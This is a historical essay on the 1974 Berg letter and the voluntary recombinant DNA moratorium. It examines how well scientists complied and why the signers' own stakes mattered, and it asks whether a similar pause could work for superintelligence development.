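# The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium letter: why scientists kept a voluntary pause, and whether superintelligence developers could

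## What did the 1974 letter ask scientists to stop doing?

The Berg letter is a one-page open letter in which eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA is DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974). The signers feared that some of the new experiments might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one, and they wanted time to find out. They could not force anyone to wait, but by most accounts everyone did, for the seven months until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, which ended the pause and recommended safety rules. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*,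 Berg (2004) noted the repeated calls for another Asilomar whenever science and public policy clash.

### Genes, plasmids and a gut bacterium

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one product of a cell, usually a protein. All organisms use much the same chemistry for this, so a bacterium can copy a frog's gene along with its own if someone inserts it in a suitable form.

The bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that it had become a favourite of geneticists in the 1950s because it grows easily, tolerates a wide range of temperatures and reproduces fast. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces this strain to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. By the 1970s,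 biologists generally believed that K-12 could no longer survive outside the laboratory. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine.

Researchers used plasmids to get new genes into *E. coli* and keep them there. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Plasmids can also pass from one bacterium to another, and some natural plasmids carry genes that protect bacteria against antibiotics.

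The cutting tools were restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make as a defence against foreign DNA. Each cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Some cut the two strands at slightly different points, which leaves a short single strand hanging from each end. These "sticky ends" match on any DNA cut by the same enzyme, so two pieces will cling together whatever organisms they came from, and a second enzyme can seal the join.

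Once a gene sits in a plasmid, the bacterium copies it every time it divides, which made the technique both attractive and worrying. Laboratory habits were casual at the time. Fredrickson describes researchers sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a plug of cotton wool between themselves and the microbes. Many of the people splicing genes were biochemists with little training in avoiding infection. If an altered strain reached somebody's gut and passed its plasmid to hardier bacteria there, the new gene might spread through a population. It might make an infection harder to treat, or enable a harmless microbe to produce a toxin. If the gene came from a tumour virus, it might conceivably cause cancer. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

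### From one student's project to the MIT meeting

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, joined Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and hoped to use it to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz, she planned to move genes in the opposite direction, joining SV40 genes to a plasmid and growing them in *E. coli* to study what each gene did.

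She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telling the class that "we were almost on the verge of genetic engineering." Her instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist named Robert Pollack, was appalled that the plan would put genes from a tumour virus into a species that lives in people. He telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition." He thought it would be a disaster if one of the agents that laboratories were handling every day proved to cause cancer in humans.

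Berg saw no real danger at first, and he expected the work to be useful against cancer. But he sought other opinions, and on a visit to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, he talked to virologists in a building dedicated to the memory of scientists who had died of diseases caught in their research. That autumn, by Fredrickson's account, he told his co-workers to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. By then the hybrid existed or was nearly finished. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in October 1971, but nobody in the group tried to put the molecule into a living cell.

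Mertz gave up the project too, for reasons that went beyond laboratory safety. She had taken a course at MIT on the possible abuses of genetic engineering, and she came to think that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it. By June 1972 she had made hybrids of her own by a much easier method. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she replied that she had destroyed them with hot steam in an autoclave.

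Accounts differ on whether Berg ever wanted to do the *E. coli* experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he had not planned to put his hybrids into bacteria. Peterson writes that he suggested the experiment to Mertz, and Fredrickson writes that he postponed it, which implies that he had planned it. Berg's own interest was probably in animal cells, but his laboratory did plan the experiment, and he stopped it.

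This kind of restraint was unusual in the field. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted a young NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, for not sharing some hybrid viruses. Watson listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis thought the viruses might be hazardous and wanted recipients to agree to precautions first. He sent samples the next month but kept pressing his superiors for a formal agreement with recipients, which the NIH eventually adopted.

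Berg and Pollack meanwhile helped to organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended at the Asilomar conference centre in January 1973. The participants found no evidence that any virus used in laboratories had caused a case of human cancer, and they barely discussed recombinant DNA. Some objected to the burden of safety measures. Francis Black of Yale argued that such measures would delay the control of cancer, and that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that faster research would save. Around this time, Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to the virus, but none had fallen ill.

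Until then, the concern had been about one virus and a method too laborious for most laboratories. The easier method used EcoRI, a restriction enzyme that a student of the biochemist Herbert Boyer had isolated at the University of California, San Francisco. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a young Stanford professor, showed that EcoRI leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, was studying plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. He and Boyer met at a conference in Honolulu in November 1972 and agreed to collaborate. By March 1973 they had cut two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, joined them, and got the product to multiply in *E. coli*. Berg's earlier technique had needed a series of fickle enzymes. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), in the history magazine Distillations, quotes Berg as saying that the new one "made it possible for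 anybody to do anything."

Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until publication, but Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal summer meetings in New England. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody called out. Later that day, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* in September.

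The wording of that request, the Singer-Söll letter, became milder before publication. In the June draft, Singer and Söll (1973) stated that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public." In the published version, they wrote only that such molecules "may prove hazardous". The change is small, but it matches what was known at the time, since there were no data on harm, only an argument that nobody could rule it out.

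Researchers continued their experiments without waiting for the Academy. By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Boyer and Cohen, without telling Berg, to put DNA from an African frog into *E. coli*. Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz's project and chose frog DNA partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns. The bacteria copied the frog DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, his account of the work, Cohen later named such composites "DNA chimeras", after the mythical beast with a lion's head and a goat's body. The experiment convinced Berg that nearly any DNA could be grown in bacteria.

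Scientists also began phoning Berg to ask for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment." He asked whether they had considered the risks and found that they had not.

The Academy passed the Singer-Söll letter to its Assembly of Life Sciences, where Singer suggested that Berg lead a study. Paul Marks, who chaired the assembly's medical division, wrote that he worried equally about the hybrid molecules and about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" of what they might do. Berg held a one-day planning meeting at MIT on 17 April 1974 with Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin.

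They soon settled on an international conference for the following February. In the ten months before it, other laboratories might well carry out the experiments the conference was to discuss. Work with herpes virus DNA, for example, looked imminent. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if the group had any guts at all, "we'd tell people not to do these experiments." They decided to do so. Four more scientists, Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness, added their names, and the Academy released the letter at a press conference on 18 July, eight days before it appeared in *Science*. The group also published it in the British journal *Nature*, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

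### The four recommendations

The Berg letter's first recommendation, which its signers called the "most important", was that scientists everywhere join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment.

Type 1 experiments involved two sorts of new bacterial plasmids. Some would introduce genes for antibiotic resistance, or for making a bacterial toxin, into strains of bacteria that did not already carry such genes. Others would combine resistances to antibiotics that doctors use, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. Both restrictions depended on what bacteria could already do, since copying an existing natural combination added little risk. The plasmid that Cohen and Boyer made in 1973 carried resistance to two antibiotics, so the pause would have applied to an experiment like theirs unless that combination already existed in nature.

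Type 2 experiments joined all or part of the DNA of an animal virus to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus. The category covered every animal virus, whether or not it was known to cause tumours. The signers reasoned that such hybrids might spread more easily among the bacteria in people and other species, and so possibly increase the incidence of cancer or other diseases. Mertz's abandoned project was clearly a Type 2 experiment.

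The second recommendation, which concerned DNA from animal cells rather than animal viruses, was much weaker. The signers only advised researchers to weigh carefully any plans to join such DNA to bacterial plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria, and said such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly." They mentioned sequences in animal cells that resemble those of tumour viruses, a concern that came from cancer research. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro of the National Cancer Institute had proposed that all vertebrates carry tumour virus genes in their own DNA, inherited from distant ancestors. If so, somebody who cloned a random piece of animal DNA might clone a cancer gene without knowing it.

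The letter firmly asked scientists to stop two classes of experiment and urged caution about a third. The frog experiment, which had done so much to cause the alarm, was in the third class, so scientists could continue it, along with similar work on fruit flies. Later accounts often leave out this distinction. The National Library of Medicine describes the letter as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and Peterson writes that leading experimenters agreed to suspend their work with recombinant DNA. Anyone relying on those summaries would think the whole field had agreed to stop.

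The other two recommendations were about what should happen in the meantime. The signers asked the director of the NIH to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways of keeping the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which became the Asilomar conference, where the scientists involved would review progress and discuss what to do about the risks.

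### What the signers conceded, and what they left out

The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experimental data existed. They recognized that following their recommendations would mean postponing, and possibly abandoning, some scientifically worthwhile experiments. They also said that judging the hazards to humans involved many theoretical and practical difficulties.

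An opponent could ask why scientists should give up valuable work over a danger that nobody had shown to exist. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would needlessly disturb the public and bring harmful restrictions on research in general. In a recollection that Fredrickson quotes, the French molecular biologist Philippe Kourilsky raised the deeper question of how anyone could find out the true risk without experimenting, and so without taking some risk. The signers' answer was a supervised programme to study the hazards while everyone else held off from the experiments most likely to produce them.

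The concession also helped the signers, because critics could not refute a claim of ignorance by pointing to the lack of evidence of harm, which the signers had already acknowledged. Critics had to argue that the risk was too small to justify a delay, and in the summer of 1974 nobody had the data to show that either. Later data favoured the critics. Berg wrote in 2004 that hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health.

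The letter had no means of enforcement. It set no penalty for scientists who ignored the request and provided no way to find out whether anyone had. Nobody had to report their experiments or sign a pledge. The signers did not ask suppliers to withhold plasmids or enzymes from scientists who might go ahead. They named no one to rule on doubtful cases, although the exception for natural combinations of resistance was bound to produce some. They did have the endorsement of the Assembly of Life Sciences, which Fredrickson thinks helped to dispel any impression that a handful of Americans had acted on impulse. But the endorsement gave them no authority over laboratories in the United States or abroad.

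The signers also did not set a date for the pause to end. The first recommendation would hold until researchers had "better evaluated" the hazards or developed adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The closing paragraph has a looser condition, that attempts at evaluation have taken place and "some resolution of the outstanding questions has been achieved." The signers did not specify how much evaluation would be enough or who would judge. The only date they gave was for the conference, early in the coming year, and they did not promise that it would release anyone from the pause.

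The signers also limited the letter to the danger to health. It does not mention Mertz's doubts about whether society wanted genetic engineering at all, or the possible use of the method in weapons. Berg later defended the same limits at Asilomar, arguing that the other questions still lay far in the future, while the experiments that might make people ill were already on the way.

The letter was a polite request with no means of enforcement, addressed to ambitious scientists in a race and based on a danger that its own signers called unproven. Why scientists followed it matters beyond biology, because some people now want a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A voluntary halt might work again if AI developers have, or could acquire, whatever held scientists back in 1974, but a letter will not be enough if it was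 peculiar to a few dozen laboratories in the 1970s.

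## Did everyone keep to the pause, and how do we know?

The usual view is that everyone kept to the pause. For university scientists this is probably close to the truth, although the evidence is thinner than most accounts suggest. Even full compliance wouldn't show that the letter changed what scientists did, because they would also have complied if none of them had wanted to do the experiments.

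A statement binds practice, with or without legal force, if four things are true:

1. It names an act clearly enough that people can tell whether they are doing it.
2. Some people could have done the act, and would have.
3. Those people refrained.
4. They refrained because of the statement.

Many well-meant declarations don't meet this standard. An appeal to "act responsibly" doesn't specify any action, so anyone can claim to comply. People who have no laboratory give up nothing by making a pledge. If people promise to stop something they have already stopped, keeping the promise makes no difference.

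### The experiments, and the people ready to do them

The signers described Type 1 and Type 2 experiments in terms a working molecular biologist would recognise, but two specialists soon misunderstood them. Ephraim Anderson, the director of a British reference laboratory for gut bacteria, had studied plasmids for years. According to Fredrickson, *Nature* dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made it look as if the signers had banned Anderson's research. He wrote to the journal at once, wishing they had been less pompous. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, thought Type 1 meant making any "bacterial plasmids that are not now known to exist." The signers meant a much narrower group, new plasmids for toxins or antibiotic resistance.

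Both mistakes made the pause look wider than it was, so they would have led people to stop more work than they were asked to. But a scientist who wanted to carry on could also use the wording to justify it. In its closing paragraph, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* urged colleagues "not to initiate" the experiments, and someone halfway through one could argue that he was not initiating anything. Still, the core of the request was clear enough that nobody could have put tumour virus genes into a bacterial plasmid in the autumn of 1974 and honestly believed that the signers had no objection.

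Some scientists were able to do the experiments covered by the pause. Cohen and Boyer had already made a plasmid of the kind it covered, and the signers wrote that "several groups" were planning to use the technique on viral, animal and bacterial DNA.

According to Time, some of the scientists who were requesting plasmids before the letter also planned the experiments that worried Berg most, implanting tumour virus genes in just the way that he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Curtiss had Type 1 experiments under way when the letter came out. The signers were therefore asking people to stop or postpone work they had already planned or begun, and it is difficult to tell whether all of them did.

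### Where "universally observed" comes from

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, looked back on the Asilomar conference after twenty years. They wrote that many scientists had reacted to the letter with consternation, but that "the moratorium was universally observed." They cited no source and did not explain how they knew. Berg repeated the sentence word for word in his 2004 article. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase in its online history of the period, also without a source.

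The claim then entered the literature on AI. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know what people preparing for those risks could learn from it. She writes in four places that compliance was universal, quoting Berg's 2004 article and the earlier one by Berg and Singer as evidence. She also points to a passage by the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who records Baltimore's worry that such a small group might not be able to bring about a pause. Baltimore had that worry before the pause took hold, so it is not evidence that everyone complied.

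All four sources for the claim repeat one sentence by Berg and Singer, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Berg had led the group that wrote the letter, and Singer had helped to organise the Asilomar conference. They first published the sentence in this form two decades after the event. In 1995 they were also arguing that regulators elsewhere could learn from how scientists had handled recombinant DNA, and that argument is more attractive if the pause held perfectly.

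Their testimony is still useful, because they knew most of the leading people in the field and would probably have heard if a well-known laboratory had openly gone ahead. But they could not have known what was happening in every laboratory in every country, and nobody inspected laboratories during the pause or collected reports from them. In a later passage that Grace quotes, Krimsky points out that nobody even monitored whether the microbes had infected the people working with them.

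Better evidence comes from what people did at the time. On the second day of the Asilomar conference, Watson called for an end to the pause. Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed in the last six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped launch. Two days later the British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on a statement that included the words "the pause is over", and the participants approved it overwhelmingly. Around 150 scientists were there, many of them rivals, along with 16 journalists. If it had been widely known that some laboratories were ignoring the pause, somebody would surely have said so in that argument. Fredrickson, who describes the meeting almost hour by hour, mentions no such accusation.

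### Looking for a breach

Fredrickson names nobody who broke the pause, though he had good sources. He ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981, and for his history he used the National Academy of Sciences' archives, the original tapes of the conference, and his own interviews with eleven participants. Grace, who quotes at length from Krimsky's 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy*, also names nobody who broke it.

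Their silence is some evidence that people kept to the pause, because many people had grievances. Richard Roblin, who drafted the letter, remembered that some people opposed any pause because they regarded free scientific inquiry as an absolute right. Boyer later called the Asilomar conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said the issue had turned into "a sort of witch hunt." They were angry about the shouting and the pressure to conform. In the complaints that Grace quotes, neither man accuses a competitor of using the pause to get ahead of him, though that would have been a natural complaint.

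A university scientist also had little to gain from a secret experiment. Fredrickson explains that researchers are rewarded for being first, which they can establish only by publishing their evidence for others to check. Anyone who made a forbidden plasmid in November 1974 would have had to either hide it or publish and admit what he had done. He might have kept quiet and used the result as a head start once the pause ended. That would have left no trace for a historian, but everyone in his laboratory would have had to keep the secret, including students and assistants after they left.

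There are nevertheless three reasons to be wary of the word "universally".

In *Self-Regulation re* (1974), a memo written a month after the letter, Cohen mentioned "very few instances" of researchers who may have been prepared to do potentially hazardous experiments. The memo is mainly about how restrained scientists had been before the letter. Cohen gave no names, and researchers who were prepared to do such experiments may not have done them.

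More troubling, Fredrickson reports that a number of researchers failed to live up to an earlier agreement, which Andrew Lewis had wanted the NIH to make with recipients of hybrid viruses. These scientists belonged to much the same community as those who received the Berg letter. They had signed the agreement, and it only asked them to take precautions, which is easier than giving up an experiment. If some of them broke a written promise, it would be surprising if nobody quietly ignored a request they hadn't signed.

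Scientists could still have broken the pause without realising it, because they had to decide for themselves whether their work fell under Type 1 or Type 2. Berg later said he was struck by how readily people saw the risks in other people's experiments "but not in their own." A group at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the NIH's rules without realising it.

One story from the 1975 conference shows how hard it is to settle such cases now. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Matthew Cobb, a biologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, reports that a researcher said he had swallowed his own engineered bacterium and come to no harm. Cobb tells this as an example of bravado. He does not say when the man made the bacterium or what genes he had added, so the work could have been allowed under the pause.

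On this evidence, no one is known to have broken the pause. Open defiance by an academic laboratory is very unlikely, but a few hidden or accidental breaches are possible, so we can't conclude that everyone kept to it.

### What scientists were free to do

How impressive the compliance was depends on how much the signers asked for, which later writers have often overstated. Distillations says that scientists "voluntarily halted their research", and Grace counts three types of delayed experiment instead of two. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) calls the popular memory of the Asilomar conference "near-mythic".

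Scientists could still clone animal DNA, which was the most important work left open to them, because the signers had only urged caution about it. Learning how the genes of higher organisms work was one of the main attractions of the new technique. The end of the pause threatened to restrict this work more than the pause had. At the Asilomar conference, a working group proposed the highest hazard class for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher clones random pieces of an animal's whole DNA. Few laboratories had the facilities that such a rule would require.

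Scientists could also transfer most bacterial genes, as long as these were unrelated to toxins or antibiotic resistance. Some of these possible transfers alarmed people more than the experiments on the list did. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric was interested in giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the tough material in plants, and hoped that people might one day get calories from food they could not otherwise use. Curtiss came to fear that such bacteria would destroy the roughage in people's diets and so cause bowel disease, including cancer. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, considered what might happen if nitrogen-fixing genes were moved into organisms that lack them. He thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but the possible damage so great that a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant by comparison. The signers had not asked anyone to defer either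 kind of experiment.

Research on the hazards could also continue. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, came to the Asilomar conference with experimental evidence that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Commercial efforts continued during the pause. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. This broke no promise, because the signers had asked only for a pause on experiments. But Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

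Scientists may have held back from more than the letter asked. Powledge (1976), in *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidlines*, reported that work on transferring genes between organisms had been in "something of a limbo" since July 1974. If that was true of the whole field, the letter discouraged work well beyond its two categories. But she was writing a year after the Asilomar conference, when scientists were still waiting for the NIH to issue its rules, so by then the letter was not the only cause of the limbo.

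### How many experiments did the letter stop?

Nobody seems to have counted how many experiments the letter stopped. The number is certainly smaller than the fame of the episode suggests, because Berg's laboratory had already abandoned the best-known one. The laboratory postponed it in 1971, and the postponement became indefinite when David Jackson left in the spring of 1972 to start a laboratory in Michigan. The letter therefore did not stop that experiment, and Berg did not have to give it up when he asked others to hold back.

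Curtiss, who was not one of the signers, is the clearest case of a scientist whose experiments the letter stopped. On 6 August 1974, eleven days after the letter appeared in *Science*, he finished a 16-page memorandum to the signers, and he sent hundreds of copies to molecular biologists around the world. He endorsed the letter's aims, though "not necessarily the scope", and wrote, "I personally pledge to cease Type I experiments." He was doing such experiments at the time. He also promised not to begin any of Type 2.

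Curtiss's case meets all four conditions, if he kept his word. He knew which experiments he meant, he was already doing them, he promised to stop, and he said in writing that he was responding to the letter. He had also told hundreds of colleagues, which made it awkward to change his mind. But he was easy to persuade. In the same memorandum he argued for tightening some of the restrictions, so he was clearly worried about the hazards himself. We can't learn much from his example about scientists who thought the scare was nonsense.

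Watson is better evidence of how reluctant scientists behaved. He signed the letter but soon regretted it and wanted to get on with his research. In an interview that Grace quotes, he remembered being depressed because he didn't know when he and his colleagues could start their experiments. This suggests that they had work waiting and did not do it. However, he put the delay at about two years, so most of it came after the pause, while scientists argued over the rules. Watson is also a special case because he had signed the request himself.

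Anderson probably didn't have to give up any research for the pause, so he isn't a clear example of another reluctant scientist who complied. With the misprint corrected, it was far from clear that the pause applied to his work.

There is little evidence about anyone beyond these men. The scientists who shocked Berg with their requests for plasmids presumably dropped or postponed their plans, and perhaps whoever was about to work with herpes virus DNA when Berg's group met at MIT did too. These histories include no statement like Curtiss's from either group. It is also hard to be sure why such people held back. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond. In France, a government research agency reviewed grants in the summer of 1974 and imposed a pause modelled on the American one, so a French biologist who stopped that summer may have been persuaded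 by the letter or may just have needed the grant.

The letter led at least one outsider to stop a Type 1 experiment already under way, and very probably kept an unknown number of others from starting experiments they had planned. That is a real achievement for a single page with no penalties attached, though much less than halting a whole field of science.

### The Soviet weapons programme

Berg and his colleagues addressed their request to "scientists throughout the world", some of whom worked in secret for their governments. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme when the Asilomar conference met, and that the "affable" members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it.

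Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. At the end, their spokesman said that they agreed with the consensus and that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. Fredrickson thought he sounded wistful and gave the impression that Soviet molecular biology was falling behind.

Outsiders learned only after the fall of the Soviet Union that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques, according to a statement by the Federation of American Scientists that Grace quotes. This is not a proven breach, because neither Cobb nor Grace dates a particular experiment to the seven months of the pause, and the programme may have been too new to have done any by then. But if Soviet scientists had done Type 1 or Type 2 experiments that winter, Berg and Singer would have had no way of knowing, and could have written in good faith that everyone had complied.

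The organisers knew about the military danger. Berg told Grace that people often suspected the Soviet Union of such research, and thought that the United States might be doing it too. The scientists felt that they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it, so they kept it off the agenda. Governments also seemed to have dealt with the problem already by agreeing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The working group on plasmids still thought that military use might be the greatest hazard, and called for an express ban by international treaty. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA.

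The best argument that scientists kept to the pause is that they worked in the open. They needed to publish, and their rivals read what they published. That argument does not apply to a weapons laboratory, where scientists could do forbidden work without having to explain it to a colleague abroad.

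## Did it matter that the signers did the experiments themselves?

Berg told Discover magazine that his group had decided to write "a letter to our friends". One explanation for the letter's success is that the signers could themselves do the work they were asking others to stop. This is partly right, but the signers gave up less than it suggests, and some of them helped decide how much they would lose.

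### What the eleven gave up

Every experiment cited in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* came from four of its signers and their co-workers. To illustrate what the new technique could do, the signers cited papers by Cohen and Boyer and unpublished results from Hogness, Davis and Boyer. The only other reference was to the Singer-Söll letter.

Cohen's memoir of the period, *DNA cloning* (2013), also describes what several of the other signers were doing. The table lists each signer's work and what he gave up because of the letter, as far as anyone has recorded it.

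| Signer | Work around 1974 | Cost of the letter to him |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Berg, Stanford | The tumour virus SV40 | Nothing new; he had shelved his best-known experiment in 1971 |
| David Baltimore, MIT | Tumour viruses | None recorded |
| Herbert Boyer, San Francisco | Restriction enzymes and better plasmids for carrying genes | None recorded |
| Stanley Cohen, Stanford | Plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics | New combinations of resistance, which he already opposed making |
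| Ronald Davis, Stanford | A bacterial virus altered to carry foreign DNA | None recorded; he published in November 1974 |
| David Hogness, Stanford | Fruit fly genes | None recorded; he published in December 1974 |
| Daniel Nathans, Johns Hopkins | Cutting up SV40 DNA with restriction enzymes | None recorded |
| Richard Roblin, Harvard | Microbiology, and the ethics of gene therapy | None recorded |
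| James Watson, Cold Spring Harbor | Running a laboratory that studied tumour viruses | Delay to experiments he wanted to start |
| Sherman Weissman, Yale | The DNA sequence of SV40 | None recorded |
| Norton Zinder, Rockefeller | Viruses that infect bacteria | None recorded |

The histories describe no signer who stopped Type 1 experiments already begun. Curtiss did so, but he was not a signer. Hogness and Davis had particularly little to lose, because the pause did not cover their work with DNA from animal cells. Both published results while it was in effect.

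Even Berg may have given up little when he called off his famous experiment. Mertz reported in her 1975 dissertation that the plasmid his group had chosen was unstable and that *E. coli* easily lost it. According to Cohen, researchers later found that inserting foreign DNA at the point Berg's group had used damages a gene the plasmid needs to copy itself in bacteria. The experiment might well have failed, but neither Berg nor the colleagues who heard he had given it up knew that in 1971.

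The tumour virus specialists probably lost more than the table shows. Nathans and a colleague had used a restriction enzyme to cut SV40 DNA into 11 pieces. Growing each piece in bacteria would have been an obvious way to get enough of it to study. The pause ruled this out for Nathans, Berg, Weissman and Watson's staff, just as the method was becoming easy. Nobody seems to have recorded which of these experiments they would otherwise have done by February 1975.

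### How Cohen and Boyer came to sign

Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the easier method, were not at the planning meeting at MIT in April 1974. Cohen (2009) explains how they became involved in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history recorded in 1995. He happened to be giving a seminar at MIT the day after the meeting, and he ran into Baltimore in an elevator. Baltimore told him that the group wanted to stop experiments that joined tumour virus genes to other DNA, and experiments that used any antibiotic resistance gene or resistance plasmid to clone DNA.

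A strict ban on resistance genes would have halted nearly all cloning with plasmids, including the work on frogs and fruit flies. Only a few of the bacteria in a dish take up a new plasmid. If the plasmid carries a resistance gene, researchers can find those bacteria by adding an antibiotic, which kills the rest. Cohen's own plasmid, the only one then known to work for cloning, carried resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline.

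Cohen told Baltimore that nobody in the group had experience with resistance plasmids. He agreed that scientists should not make new combinations of resistance, but he saw no danger in using a resistance gene that *E. coli* already had. His earlier experiments had followed this rule. When he moved a gene from another bacterium into *E. coli* in 1973, he chose one for resistance to penicillins because *E. coli* strains resistant to both penicillins and tetracycline were already common.

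Back in California, Cohen phoned Boyer and complained that the group was about to condemn the kind of experiment they had published. He began drafting a separate public letter for them both to sign, which would have defended work with resistance plasmids but opposed new combinations of resistance. Berg heard about it and suggested they sign his letter instead. Cohen agreed on condition that he could accept its recommendations, and over several drafts the group substantially changed the passage on resistance. Berg then invited Hogness and Davis to sign too. Cohen thought Berg wanted the agreement of people who could do the experiments.

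This is Cohen's memory after two decades, and it presents him as the one who corrected a mistake. His 2013 memoir leaves out the rival letter and says only that the group invited the four of them to help with the final recommendations. Yi says that Boyer and Cohen decided to sign together but doesn't explain why. Still, the final text fits Cohen's earlier, fuller account, because Type 1 has the exceptions he says he asked for.

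If that recollection is correct, Berg gained two signatures and avoided a public dissent by the inventors of the method, which would have given reluctant biologists a respectable reason to carry on. In return, Berg's group had to ask for less. The narrower request may also have been better, since Cohen knew more about resistance plasmids than they did. His scientific argument and his interest in continuing his research both favored that request, so it is hard to say which of them shaped the letter.

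### What a practitioner's signature can do

Scientists who sign a call to pause their own experiments can stop that work in their own laboratories. Their signatures can also persuade other people that the concern is sincere, because the signers stand to lose by acting on it, and can reassure rivals that nobody will overtake them while they wait.

The effect on the signers' own laboratories was probably modest, and it fell mainly on the tumour virus specialists.

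Sincerity mattered more, as an episode from earlier in 1974 shows. Cohen and Boyer had ended the draft of their paper on frog DNA by asking scientists to consider the possible hazards of such experiments. Donald Brown, who had supplied the frog DNA and was one of the journal's referees, called the sentence "a vague ominous warning", as quoted by Grace. Cohen recalls that Brown also pointed out that their worries had not stopped them from doing the work. Cohen and Boyer removed the sentence. The signers of the Berg letter, by contrast, asked scientists to "join with the members of this committee" in holding back, so they were at least promising to hold back themselves.

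Berg believed the public trusted the signers because they did the experiments themselves. In a 2004 passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that the scientists who raised the alarm "had every incentive to be left free to pursue their dream." Readers had good reason to take them seriously because they were arguing against their own interests.

But many people took the warning more seriously than its signers did. In May 1974 the New York Times had reported the frog experiment as a promising advance for medicine and farming. After the press conference in July, according to Cohen, people reasoned that "if the researchers themselves are concerned, then the dangers must be truly horrific." Cohen had told Berg a day or two earlier that the press conference was a mistake. Berg later told Grace that his committee members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say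 the risk was zero. They had no easy way to show that they were worried enough to wait but not especially frightened.

The reassurance to rivals is harder to document, but the competition was fierce. A few days after the frog experiment succeeded in 1973, Hogness asked Cohen for his plasmid to try the same thing with fruit flies. Cohen had no tenure, and Hogness was a famous professor in a powerful department. Cohen was inclined to agree until Boyer asked him whether he was crazy. Cohen then refused, fearing that Hogness would publish at about the same time and get the credit. Berg, who headed Hogness's department, was furious. Cohen gave in a few weeks before his own first paper appeared that November.

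Less than a year later, all four men signed the same letter. A biologist elsewhere who was considering a Type 1 experiment now knew that the people most likely to do it before him had publicly promised not to try. If he waited, they would probably not get there first, though he had only their word for it.

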